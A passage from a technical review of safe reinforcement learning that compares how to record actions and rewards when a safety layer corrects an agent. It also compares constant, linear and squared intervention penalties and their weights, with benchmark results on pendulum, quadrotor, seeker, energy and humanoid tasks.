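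This comparison excludes masking for two reasons. An agent that picks from a list of verified actions has no separate executed action to store, and when actions come from a continuous range, storing the scaled-down actions makes the learning data inconsistent.

On the quadrotor, the penalty tuple gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, in training curves averaged over the five variants. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalty tuple, improved results for projection but worsened them for replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have produced the executed action itself.

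They also tested the trained quadrotor agents over 30 episodes. Each cell below gives the mean reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps on which the layer intervened. Replacement here means drawing a random verified action. The averages weight the five variants equally.

| Layer and algorithm | Naive | Penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, PPO (continuous) | −0.31, 47% | −0.33, 44% | −0.44, 68% | −0.39, 57% |
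| Projection, PPO (discrete) | −0.34, 46% | −0.24, 2% | −0.44, 74% | −0.35, 16% |
| Projection, TD3 | −0.25, 26% | −0.22, 26% | −0.21, 28% | −0.21, 28% |
| Projection, DQN | −0.09, 12% | −0.05, 0% | −0.06, 0% | −0.05, 0% |
| Projection, SAC | −0.20, 52% | −0.19, 49% | −0.19, 49% | −0.20, 49% |
| **Projection, average** | −0.24, 37% | −0.21, 24% | −0.27, 44% | −0.24, 30% |
| Replacement, PPO (continuous) | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
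| Replacement, PPO (discrete) | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
| Replacement, TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| Replacement, DQN | −0.05, 0% | −0.06, 0% | −0.07, 1% | −0.07, 0% |
| Replacement, SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |
| **Replacement, average** | −0.18, 8% | −0.16, 6% | −0.25, 36% | −0.24, 17% |

The penalty tuple still has the best averages, but much of its advantage comes from PPO. With replacement, the gain in average reward comes entirely from the two PPO variants, mostly the continuous one, while the penalty made no difference to SAC and slightly lowered the rewards of TD3 and DQN. With projection, discrete PPO accounts for more than half of the total gain, and its interventions fell from 46% of steps to 2%. Even so, its reward rose by only 0.10, which is less than the standard deviations of 0.14 without the penalty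 and 0.13 with it.

Under projection, the executed-action tuple also looks worse in the trained agents than in the training curves. Compared with the naive tuple, it raised the rewards of the three off-policy algorithms by 0.01 to 0.04 but lowered those of continuous and discrete PPO by 0.13 and 0.10, which made its average the worst of the four. The damage to PPO was greatest under replacement, where the layer ended up intervening on more than 80% of steps. These results fit the theory that executed actions suit off-policy learning better, though the off-policy gains are small.

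Krasowski and colleagues also tested replacement with a failsafe controller, using only the naive and penalty tuples. For discrete PPO, the penalty improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut interventions from 41% of steps to 1%. For continuous PPO, it cut interventions from 27% to 8%, but the reward fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31, so an agent can learn to avoid interventions without getting better at its task.

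On the pendulum, the choice of tuple made little difference to most of the trained agents. TD3, DQN and SAC all finished with mean rewards between −0.07 and −0.10, whichever tuple they used, and the layer hardly ever intervened. The penalty didn't help them. Under both projection and random replacement, SAC scored −0.10 with the penalty and −0.08 with the naive tuple, but that gap is well within the variation between episodes.

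PPO with executed actions was again the main exception. Under projection, continuous PPO scored −1.14 with the executed-action tuple and −0.06 with the naive one, and the layer intervened on 76% of steps. Discrete PPO scored −0.52 and −0.15 respectively. The pendulum results are therefore a good reason to avoid executed-action tuples with PPO, but little reason to add a penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty tuple where possible, and the executed-action tuple only with off-policy algorithms. They base the first recommendation on two tasks in which safety and reward largely coincide. Reward is highest when the pendulum is upright and when the quadrotor is near its fixed point, both far from the states the safety layer prevents. A penalty that drives the agent away from the layer's limits therefore also drives it towards the reward. This does not hold for the drone's task,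 because its gauge is close to the wall.

Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that the penalty could fail altogether if the agent learns to exploit the changed reward. They used only a constant penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether a penalty that grows with the size of the correction would work better. They also leave open whether a penalty is enough or the algorithm must also correct its gradient for the layer's changes.

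### Two recommendations from 2026

Researchers still disagree about which action to store. In the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (not Murphy's survey of the same title), Ghoshana Bista recommends training the critic on the executed action. Bista argues that training on the proposed action assigns outcomes to actions the system never carried out, and lists the resulting wrong action values as a common failure.

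Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, store the proposed action for the policy they are training. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with some data from the environment and a definition of failure, and learns everything else in repeated rounds. Each round has three stages:

1. The algorithm trains a *dynamics model*, a group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Disagreement between the networks shows where the predictions are unreliable.
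2. It uses the model to train a safety filter that avoids both failures and regions where the model is unreliable.
3. It trains the control policy behind the filter, partly in the real environment and partly in the model, and adds the new real data to the model's training set.

When the filter changes an action in the real environment, the algorithm stores one tuple in the control policy's data and another in the dynamics model's data. The policy's tuple contains the proposed action and the reward minus the size of the correction, while the model's contains the executed action and the original reward. If the drone used this method, its policy would learn from the proposed action of +1 with a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, and its model would learn that braking at −1 leads to 8.5 metres.

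The dynamics model predicts how the environment responds to an action, so it needs the action that was executed. A tuple that paired +1 with 8.5 metres would teach the model that accelerating towards the wall slows the drone down. Because the filter trains inside this model, it could then learn to allow dangerous actions.

Training the control policy requires recording the proposed action, because the penalty depends on it. Suppose the designer recorded the executed action instead and subtracted a penalty of 1 for each intervention. If the agent proposes −1, the tuple holds −1 with a reward of 1. If the agent proposes +1 and the layer changes it to −1, the tuple holds −1 with a reward of 0. If three out of four executions of −1 followed an intervention, the critic would learn an average reward of 0.25 for an action that earned 1 every time before the penalty. The penalty would lower the estimated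 value of safe braking and leave the estimate for +1 unchanged.

Dyna-SAuR trains its control policy with an off-policy algorithm based on TD3. Off-policy algorithms can learn from executed actions, and the usual advice is to store those. That advice does not apply once there is a penalty, because the penalty for a proposed action has to be stored with that action. Storing both tuples, as Krasowski and colleagues did, also meets this condition because only the tuple with the proposed action includes the penalty.

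Bista's rule is right for a critic that scores executed actions. A critic does this when the safety layer is the last stage of the policy, or when the algorithm searches only among verified actions. The objection to recording proposed actions is weaker when the layer counts as part of the environment, because 20.8 is then the correct target for proposing +1. That target becomes wrong only if the designer removes the layer.

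The rule doesn't address the main decision for PPO, because PPO's critic usually estimates only the value of a state and takes no action as input. PPO needs the proposed action to calculate how likely the policy was to choose it.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and at most one failure per run on the cart task. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the penalty or the choice of stored action contributed. Their ablations on the cart task don't show this either, because they changed how the filter was trained.

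A designer can also store the proposed and executed actions in separate fields, as Bista's example code does. If the designer also stores the plain reward, an off-policy algorithm can build any of the four tuples from old data, and can recalculate the penalties if their size or formula changes during training.

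## Choosing the form of the penalty

Once the designer has decided to store a penalised reward with the proposed action, the penalty still needs a formula. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, write the general rule as follows:

penalised reward = r − w · P(proposed action, executed action)

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty and P sets its form. P is 0 whenever the layer lets the proposal through. When the layer intervenes, designers mostly use one of three forms:

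- constant: P = 1
- linear: P = ‖proposed − executed‖, the correction size
- squared: P = ‖proposed − executed‖²

The table applies them to the drone at 7 metres with a weight of 1, where projection changes every proposal above −1 to −1.

| Proposed acceleration | Correction size | Constant | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| +2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

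A constant penalty is the same for the harmless proposal of −0.5 as for full acceleration towards the wall, whereas a squared penalty is 36 times smaller for the harmless proposal. Penalties based on correction size therefore reduce the effect of a cautious verifier but don't remove it.

Correction size is less informative when the layer doesn't project. A failsafe controller that always brakes at −2 corrects a proposal of −0.9 by 1.1, even though the proposal is only 0.1 outside the verified range. The penalty then measures how far the proposal is from the failsafe action rather than from the verified range. Where there is no meaningful distance between actions, as with A, B and C in the earlier example, only the constant form is available.

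In that example, A earns 1, B is safe but earns 0, and the unsafe C earns 0.5 on average because the layer often turns it into A. A constant penalty of 0.3 lowers C to 0.2, still above B, while a penalty of 0.6 lowers it to −0.1, below B. A remains the best choice under either penalty, so the difference matters mainly while the agent has little experience of A. During that period, an agent given the 0.6 penalty learns to prefer B to C.

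Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use a harsher form in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. When their layer intervenes, a backup policy takes over the machine, but the learning algorithm treats the episode as finished and records a reward of −1. For the drone, the critic's target for +1 would fall from 20.8 to −1. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so a rejected proposal always ranks below every verified action. The designer therefore doesn't have to find a penalty large enough to ensure this. But all rejected proposals still have the same value.

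### Task value minus expected penalties

A penalty also affects the agent's estimates for actions that the layer allows. Let h be the penalty on a given step, including its weight. For a fixed policy, the critic now learns the expected sum of r − h, which Markgraf and colleagues split into two sums:

q_penalised(s, u) = E[Σ γ^k (r_k − h_k)] = E[Σ γ^k r_k] − E[Σ γ^k h_k] = q_task(s, u) − q_pen(s, u)

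Here q_task is the value the critic would have learned without a penalty, and q_pen is the expected discounted sum of penalties from this step on. An algorithm that follows the critic's slope therefore follows the slope of q_task minus the slope of q_pen, which steers the policy away from actions that lead to interventions.

We can separate the present penalty from the later ones:

q_pen(s, u) = h(s, u) + γ · E[v_pen(s′)]

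where v_pen(s′) is the expected total of penalties from the next state. Under projection, proposals that lead to the same executed action also lead to the same next state, so v_pen(s′) is as flat as the task value in the directions that lead straight out of the verified set. Only the present penalty restores a slope there. The later penalties influence the choice between actions that the layer executes differently, including actions it has verified.

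Suppose the drone at 7 metres has a squared penalty with weight 0.5, and that after this step its policy always proposes whatever acceleration would bring it to rest in one second.

| Proposed | Executed | State after one second | Penalty now | Penalty on the next step | q_pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 8.5 m, 1 m/s | 2 | 0.5 | 2.495 |
| −1 | −1 | 8.5 m, 1 m/s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 8.25 m, 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

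At 8.5 metres and 1 metre per second, the policy proposes −1 but the layer allows only −2, so the correction has size 1. From 8.25 metres the drone can slow down gently and stop at its gauge without an intervention. The penalty therefore favours −1.5 over −1, even though the layer verifies both.

### The slope each form provides

The present penalty restores a slope only if it grows with the correction. In the earlier one-step example, the policy proposes u, the layer executes min(u, 1), and the reward is −(executed action − 0.5)². The reward is flat when u is above 1, so any slope there comes from the penalty. A squared penalty with weight 0.5 subtracts 0.5(u − 1)² from the reward, which gives it a slope of −(u − 1).

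| Proposed action u | Slope with constant penalty | Slope with linear penalty, weight 0.5 | Slope with squared penalty, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

The squared penalty pushes hardest on the worst proposals, but its slope falls to zero at the boundary. If each update moves the proposal by a tenth of the slope, a proposal of 2 falls to about 1.35 after 10 updates and 1.005 after 50, but never reaches the boundary at 1. The linear penalty moves the proposal by 0.05 per update, so it reaches 1 after 20 updates. Just below 1, the task reward has a slope of −1, so further updates move the proposal towards the best action, 0.5.

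Approximation errors in a learned critic can reduce this difference by extending the task's downward slope slightly beyond 1. Where the squared penalty does leave the policy just outside the verified range, each correction is tiny but still counts as an intervention. When the best action lies on the boundary, a linear penalty can instead keep the proposal moving back and forth across it, because the penalty's slope does not weaken near the limit and the updates have a fixed size.

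A constant penalty lowers the reward suddenly as u passes 1 but has no slope above 1, so a deterministic policy with an exact critic would learn nothing from it. In practice, the critic network may smooth the drop into a slope, and a randomised policy may sample actions on both sides of 1. Sampling helps only while the policy's average proposal is close enough to 1 for some samples to fall below 1. When the average is further above 1, a linear or squared penalty would still help, because it penalises a sample of 2.5 less than a sample of 3.5.

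The constant penalties in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor benchmark partly fit this account. Under projection, the penalty did not reduce interventions for TD3, whose policy is deterministic. But it also barely helped SAC, which uses a randomised policy, so the penalty's lack of slope can't be the whole explanation.

### When the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

An intervention penalty need not change which policy is best. Suppose the policy with the highest task return behind the layer is changed to propose the actions the layer would have executed. If the agent can propose those actions directly and the layer lets them through, the changed policy behaves identically and incurs no penalty. Its penalised return therefore equals the highest task return, which is the most any policy can achieve under the penalty. This holds for all three forms of the penalty and for any weight.

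The penalty also settles ties. Of the drone's equivalent proposals at 7 metres, −1, +1 and +2, only −1 avoids a charge.

A perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, meets the condition because it always outputs an action from the agent's own action space and never changes a safe action. Their optimality theorem needs no penalty, and they train without one. Zhang and colleagues also train without a penalty, and argue that the policy can adapt to the filter without a safety term competing with the task reward. Since a penalty cannot raise the best attainable task return, the reason to add one must be its effect on how the agent learns.

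Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly argue that an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting. They add that, in practice, the weight still affects the trained controller, which is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions. The condition can fail in at least three ways.

Suppose the drone is at rest at its gauge, where the layer verifies accelerations up to about +0.41. The policy proposes 0 on average, with exploration noise of standard deviation 0.5, so about 20% of its proposals exceed the limit. With a weight of 1, the average penalty for that second is 0.20 in the constant form, 0.06 in the linear form and 0.03 in the squared form.

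Despite the noise, the drone ends the second close enough to the gauge to earn its point about 84% of the time. A constant penalty of 5 would subtract 1.02 on average, more than the 0.84 it earns, so the drone would score higher by hovering somewhere else. A squared penalty with the same weight would subtract only 0.14. Squaring therefore gives the smallest penalty of the three when the best behaviour is close to the limit and the noise is small.

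**A restricted policy.** An agent may be unable to propose the right action in every state because it lacks information or because its network is too simple. Suppose it must propose the same action u in two equally common states, X and Y. The layer caps the action at 1 in X and at 0 in Y, and the reward equals the executed action. Without a penalty, the best proposal is 1, which earns 1 in X and 0 in Y. With a linear penalty of weight 2, a proposal between 0 and 1 earns u in X and loses 2u in Y, so the best proposal is 0 and the agent gives up its reward in X. With a squared penalty of the same weight, the best proposal is 0.25. An agent that could tell X from Y would propose 1 in X and 0 in Y and incur no penalty.

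Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, describe the same problem in robots that copy a reference motion. If an obstacle could be just left or just right of the hand's path and the policy can't observe which, the policy can't learn from a penalty which way to move. They trained a policy from scratch with the recipe of an earlier system, TWIST2, then fine-tuned it in simulation behind a control barrier filter, with and without penalties and with and without information about the nearest constraint. Violations still occurred because the filter can relax its constraints when it finds no feasible correction.

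| Further training of the TWIST2-style policy | Time in violation | Typical correction (radians) | Tracking error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 19.3% | 0.458 | 3.77 |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 0.343 | 5.45 |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 0.251 | 3.54 |
| Filter, penalties and constraint information | 1.7% | 0.188 | 4.33 |

The penalties reduced violations in both cases, but they added 1.7 centimetres of tracking error without the constraint information and 0.8 with it. Some of this added error may be unavoidable, because the obstacles could overlap the reference motion and a robot that kept clear of them then had to depart from it. A second policy, SONIC, showed the same pattern with smaller differences, and the changes in its tracking error were within the spread between training runs.

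A constant penalty can lower the best task return when the safety layer has a failsafe action that the agent cannot propose. Suppose the drone's safety layer can trigger an emergency brake of −3, while the agent can propose nothing stronger than −2. Relying on the emergency brake might let the drone approach faster and reach the gauge two seconds sooner, for a gain of 2 points. The agent can get that braking only through an intervention, so a constant penalty of 3 outweighs the gain. The designer may still want the penalty if emergency braking wears out the drone.

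Wagener and colleagues derive a limit on how much their harsher form can cost. They compare the trained policy with any other policy running without the layer:

loss in return ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the probability that the comparison policy would at some point take an action that the layer overrides, and ε is how far training falls short of the best penalised return. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The bound is then 20 points plus ε if P = 0.1, and just ε if P = 0. It also covers reward that the agent loses when a cautious layer forbids safe actions, since the comparison policy is free to take them.

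### Why potential-based shaping does not replace the penalty

There is a way of changing rewards that preserves the best policy without any of these conditions. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell add the following term to each reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a function of the state that the designer chooses, for example to give higher values to states nearer the goal. Over an endless episode with a bounded potential, the terms cancel one another:

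[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return from the starting state by the same amount, so it preserves the order of all policies, including noisy and restricted ones. An intervention penalty depends on the proposed action and doesn't cancel out across steps, so it can change the order even when the best policy remains the best.

However, potential-based shaping can't restore the slope that projection removes. Proposals of +1 and +2 take the drone from the same state to the same next state, so they receive the same F. The reward can distinguish them only if it depends on the proposal itself, but then the designer loses the general guarantee.

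### Comparing the forms in experiments

Researchers often prefer penalties that grow with the correction, but the experimental evidence for this choice is weaker than the theoretical argument. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, Markgraf and Althoff (2023) trained agents to run the batteries and heating of five simulated households. Electricity prices rose with total demand, and a projection layer enforced limits on power, temperature and battery charge. The penalty was linear with a weight of 1. They used MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees information about all the households during training, and IPPO, a version whose critic does not. The table shows the best trained models. The lowest achievable household cost, calculated with perfect knowledge of the day, was 12,966.

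| Algorithm | Penalty | Total household cost | Peak load (kW) | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | None | 13,454 | 29.1 | 446 |
| MAPPO | Linear | 13,088 | 20.9 | 48 |
| IPPO | None | 13,348 | 26.4 | 408 |
| IPPO | Linear | 13,109 | 22.5 | 98 |

The penalty closed 75% of the gap to the optimal cost for MAPPO and 63% for IPPO. This is good evidence that a linear penalty helped on this task, but the workshop paper includes no constant penalty for comparison. Markgraf and colleagues cite a conference version of the same work as showing that proportional penalties often do better than constant ones or none. They also cite Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone flights as confirmation, but those flights compared squared intervention penalties with training without a filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say they chose the squared form after experimenting, but give no results for the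 alternatives.

Constant penalties can be hard to tune. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, on a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing and a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid the safety layer above all else. This result doesn't show that a linear or squared penalty would have worked better. Eisele and colleagues used a linear penalty in Dyna-SAuR but did not isolate its effect.

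The humanoid experiments are more recent and tested several penalties in combination. Mohnot and colleagues penalise the correction with a formula that levels off:

P = 1 − exp(−correction size² / σ²)

The size of a correction is measured by how much the filter changes the robot's contact forces and movement. The formula behaves like a squared penalty for small corrections and approaches 1 for large ones, so a single extreme proposal cannot outweigh the task reward. The disadvantage is that its slope approaches zero far from the boundary. In the min(u, 1) example, with a weight of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the slope is −0.68 at u = 1.2 but only −0.07 at u = 2.

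Their method adds a penalty for how far the raw proposal breaks the filter's safety condition. The penalty grows linearly without limit, so it still has a slope for extreme proposals. A second penalty covers *slack*, the amount by which the filter relaxes its constraints, because an unsafe proposal can lead to more slack instead of a larger correction, which a penalty on corrections alone would miss.

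In tests with spherical obstacles, penalising corrections brought most of the improvement, and penalising raw proposals added a smaller gain. The choice of a third penalty mattered little. Time in violation was 0.94% with the slack penalty, 0.97% with a penalty on actual violations, and 0.88% with a penalty on an intermediate safety condition. Mohnot and colleagues conclude that the policy mainly needs some signal about what the filter had to do. They did not test a constant penalty, so the preference for proportional forms is still based largely on the slope argument.

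### Penalties for differentiable layers

Subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't solve the problem when the safety layer is the last stage of the policy, because the layer's Jacobian still removes the critic's gradient in the directions that point straight out of the verified set. The penalty has to reach the policy without passing through the Jacobian.

The simpler way is a *per-sample loss*, which adds the squared correction directly to the quantity that the policy update minimises:

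policy update = (slope of q_task through the layer) − (slope of w‖proposed − executed‖²)

In the min(u, 1) example, at u = 2 with a weight of 0.5, the task part of the gradient is 0 and the loss contributes −1, so the proposal moves towards the verified range. The loss accounts only for the present step. For the drone at 7 metres, it is 2 for a proposal of +1 and 0 for both −1 and −1.5, although −1 leads to an intervention one second later. The loss also falls to zero at the boundary of the verified range, so it does not push the proposal further inside.

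Markgraf and colleagues proposed a *penalty critic* to account for later interventions. It is a second network with the same structure as the task critic, but it takes the proposed action as its input and learns q_pen from this target:

w‖proposed − executed‖² + γ · q_pen(s′, u′)

where u′ is the policy's next proposal. The algorithm subtracts the slope of this critic without passing it through the layer. For the drone, an accurate penalty critic would estimate 0.495 for −1 and 0 for −1.5, and so would favour the gentler approach to the gauge.

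In a demonstration with one fixed state and 50 policy updates, the per-sample loss moved the proposal to the boundary of the verified set, while the penalty critic moved it inside. The penalty critic has this advantage only if there are later interventions to count or the network smooths the corner at the boundary. In the one-step min(u, 1) example, an exact penalty critic would have the same slope as the per-sample loss.

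Markgraf and colleagues tested both methods with TD3 on their four simulated tasks, using four weights for each. The table gives the mean return at the best weight and lists the reward penalty for comparison. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Layer in the environment, reward penalty | Layer in the policy, per-sample loss | Layer in the policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
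| Quadrotor | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both methods improved on the plain differentiable layer in every task. The per-sample loss did best on the seeker task, where the shortest safe route runs along the edge of the obstacles, so stopping at the boundary does not hurt performance. The penalty critic did better on the other three, where good actions are more often inside the verified set. Choosing the best of four weights after testing inflates the results for all three methods, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between test episodes.

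For A2C, the penalty critic makes the same updates as a reward penalty, because the algorithm learns only state values. The per-sample loss still differs from a reward penalty, because the designer can apply it to the mean of the policy's random proposals. On the pendulum, the per-sample loss reached −7.1 at its best weight, against −24.6 for the reward penalty, possibly because the loss gives the policy an exact gradient, while A2C has to estimate the effect of a reward penalty from noisy samples.

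The main drawback of these methods is that differentiating through the layer takes roughly 3 to 12 times the computing time of training with the layer in the environment. Neither the loss nor the penalty critic adds much to this, and a reward penalty with the layer in the environment adds no measurable time. The increase was smallest in the seeker task because its layer only checks whether an action lies inside a known set. In the other three tasks, the layer has to check that a whole set of possible next states fits inside the safe region.

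## Choosing the size of the penalty

Whatever form the penalty takes, its weight determines how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid an intervention. Suppose a robot's shortest route to its goal runs through a narrow passage that takes 20 steps to cross. Exploration noise triggers the safety layer on one step in five, so the robot can expect 4 interventions. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. A detour never triggers the layer, but the extra travel reduces its return to 0.4. Standing still gives a return of 0. With a constant penalty p per intervention and no discounting, the expected return from taking the passage is 1 − 4p.

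| Penalty per intervention | Passage | Detour | Best choice | Best choice if there is no detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Passage | Passage |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie | Passage |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Detour | Passage |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Detour | Standing still |

Taking the passage is the robot's best choice while the penalty is below 0.15. If there is no detour, it stays the best choice up to 0.25, and beyond that the robot does best by standing still. It then never triggers the safety layer, so a designer who watched only the intervention count would think the penalty had worked.

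Both thresholds come from the same calculation:

largest usable penalty = (task return of the wanted behaviour − task return of the best alternative) / (extra interventions that the wanted behaviour causes)

A linear penalty replaces the count of corrections with the sum of their sizes, and a squared penalty replaces it with the sum of their squares. If each of the 4 corrections has size 0.1, their squares add up to 0.04, and the robot keeps using the passage until the weight reaches 15. A good weight for one form of penalty is therefore a poor guide to a good weight for another. Multiplying every task reward by 10 would also multiply the weight at which the robot stops using the passage by 10.

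The threshold also changes during training. If the robot's noise falls until the layer intervenes on only one step in 20, the passage causes 1 intervention and the threshold against the detour rises to 0.6. With a penalty of 0.3, the passage is worth −0.2 to the noisy robot and 0.7 to the steadier one. A robot that switched to the detour early in training may never try the passage again, and so may never learn that the passage is now worth more.

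*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes a similar dependence when the agent is penalised for failing. Some algorithms, including SAC, add a bonus for random behaviour, and a large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty. The smallest penalty that keeps the agent safe also depends on the reward function and the discount factor, so a designer who changes any of these should check the penalty again.

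A penalty can also be too small to change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot could learn a slower, careful crossing that lowers its task return to 0.9 but causes only 1 intervention. Its return after the penalty is 0.9 − p, which is higher than the fast crossing's when p is above about 0.033 and higher than the detour's when p is below 0.5. A designer who wants the careful crossing has to pick a penalty between these limits, usually without knowing either.

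### Results at different weights

The main evidence on penalty weights comes from the March 2026 comparison by Markgraf and colleagues. They trained TD3 and A2C with a squared penalty on the four tasks described earlier. They tested weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, again with seven training runs per setting and ten test seeds per run. They tuned the algorithms' other settings without a safety layer and did not retune them afterwards.

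The first table gives the mean return and standard deviation with the layer in the environment. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm and task | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, pendulum | −11.5 ± 7.2 | −13.2 ± 8.2 | −29.3 ± 19.4 | −23.3 ± 21.2 | −45.5 ± 23.7 |
| TD3, quadrotor | −49.4 ± 6.8 | −49.8 ± 12.4 | −43.8 ± 13.7 | −43.3 ± 16.7 | −42.8 ± 11.8 |
| TD3, seeker | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −34.2 ± 20.1 | −32.7 ± 20.7 | −39.1 ± 16.6 | −48.1 ± 15.9 |
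| TD3, energy | −16.1 ± 8.8 | −18.7 ± 8.8 | −20.0 ± 8.7 | −23.1 ± 12.0 | −20.9 ± 8.0 |
| A2C, pendulum | −177.1 ± 31.3 | −32.9 ± 57.9 | −24.6 ± 40.6 | −114.2 ± 78.0 | −156.4 ± 64.0 |
| A2C, quadrotor | −66.1 ± 20.1 | −50.5 ± 8.2 | −52.8 ± 12.6 | −50.3 ± 13.4 | −51.5 ± 14.8 |
| A2C, seeker | −19.5 ± 19.9 | −22.0 ± 20.2 | −41.3 ± 15.5 | −50.2 ± 15.0 | −56.1 ± 14.3 |
| A2C, energy | −14.1 ± 7.9 | −14.1 ± 7.9 | −13.9 ± 7.8 | −13.7 ± 7.8 | −13.4 ± 7.8 |

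The second gives the mean number of interventions per test episode.

| Algorithm and task | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, pendulum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TD3, quadrotor | 194.2 | 170.1 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| TD3, seeker | 83.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| TD3, energy | 17.2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A2C, pendulum | 170.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
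| A2C, quadrotor | 199.9 | 161.6 | 98.3 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| A2C, seeker | 56.9 | 66.4 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A2C, energy | 17.5 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

No single weight gives the best return in all eight rows. The best return comes without a penalty in three rows and at the highest weight in two.

The penalty worked as intended on the quadrotor. For TD3, a weight of 0.1 changed little, but 0.5 cut interventions by two thirds and raised the return from −49.4 to −43.8. Quadrupling the weight to 2 raised it by only one more point. A2C's return rose by about 16 points, nearly all at a weight of 0.1, where the layer still corrected it about 160 times per episode. Return and interventions can therefore improve at different weights.

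On the pendulum, A2C did well only in a narrow range of penalty weights. Its return rose from −177 without a penalty to about −25 at a weight of 0.5, then fell to −156 at a weight of 2. At that weight, it still triggered the safety layer far less often than without a penalty, so the agent had learned to avoid interventions without learning to balance the pendulum.

Without the penalty, TD3 solved the pendulum task with almost no interventions. Adding the penalty lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5 at the highest weight. In the energy task, TD3's interventions disappeared as the weight rose, and its return fell by up to 7 points.

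Many of the standard deviations are as large as the effects. They combine differences between training runs with differences between test episodes. The most pessimistic assumption is that all the variation comes from the training runs, so that each mean averages only seven independent results. The next table uses that assumption to estimate a standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, for six of the changes.

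| Compared with no penalty | Change in return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, pendulum, weight 0.5 | +152.5 | 19.4 |
| A2C, quadrotor, weight 1 | +15.8 | 9.1 |
| TD3, quadrotor, weight 2 | +6.6 | 5.1 |
| TD3, energy, weight 1 | −7.0 | 5.6 |
| A2C, seeker, weight 1 | −30.8 | 9.4 |
| TD3, pendulum, weight 2 | −34.0 | 9.4 |

A2C's gain on the pendulum is clear, and so are the losses in the last two rows. TD3's gain on the quadrotor and its loss in the energy task could be due to chance, but the drops in interventions in those two tasks are much larger than their standard errors.

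The averages can also hide failed runs. At a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation for A2C on the pendulum is larger than the average loss. Six runs that scored −7 and one that scored −130 would produce the same mean and nearly the same spread. If the results split this way, the agent solved the task in most runs and failed badly in one.

### Agreement between safety and the task

One explanation for the differences is that a penalty helps when the most rewarding behaviour also keeps clear of the safety layer's limits. This is largely true of the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, but in the seeker task the best safe route passes close to an obstacle.

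The energy task is harder to classify. The agent has to limit electricity costs while keeping the indoor temperature near a set point. Markgraf and colleagues first say that agreement depends on which aim dominates at the time, but they group the task with the two balancing tasks when they discuss the results.

| Task | Agreement | Effect on TD3's return | Effect on A2C's return |
|---|---|---|---|
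| Pendulum | Close | Lower at every weight | Much higher at 0.1 and 0.5, then mostly lost |
| Quadrotor | Close | Higher from 0.5 | Higher at every weight |
| Seeker | Poor | Little change up to 0.5, then lower | Slightly lower at 0.1, then much lower |
| Energy | Mixed or close | Lower at every weight | Slightly higher, well within the spread |

Agreement explains the quadrotor results, the seeker results at high weights, and A2C's gains on the pendulum. It doesn't explain why TD3 got worse on the pendulum, why A2C lost most of its gain there at higher weights, or why the two algorithms responded differently in the energy task.

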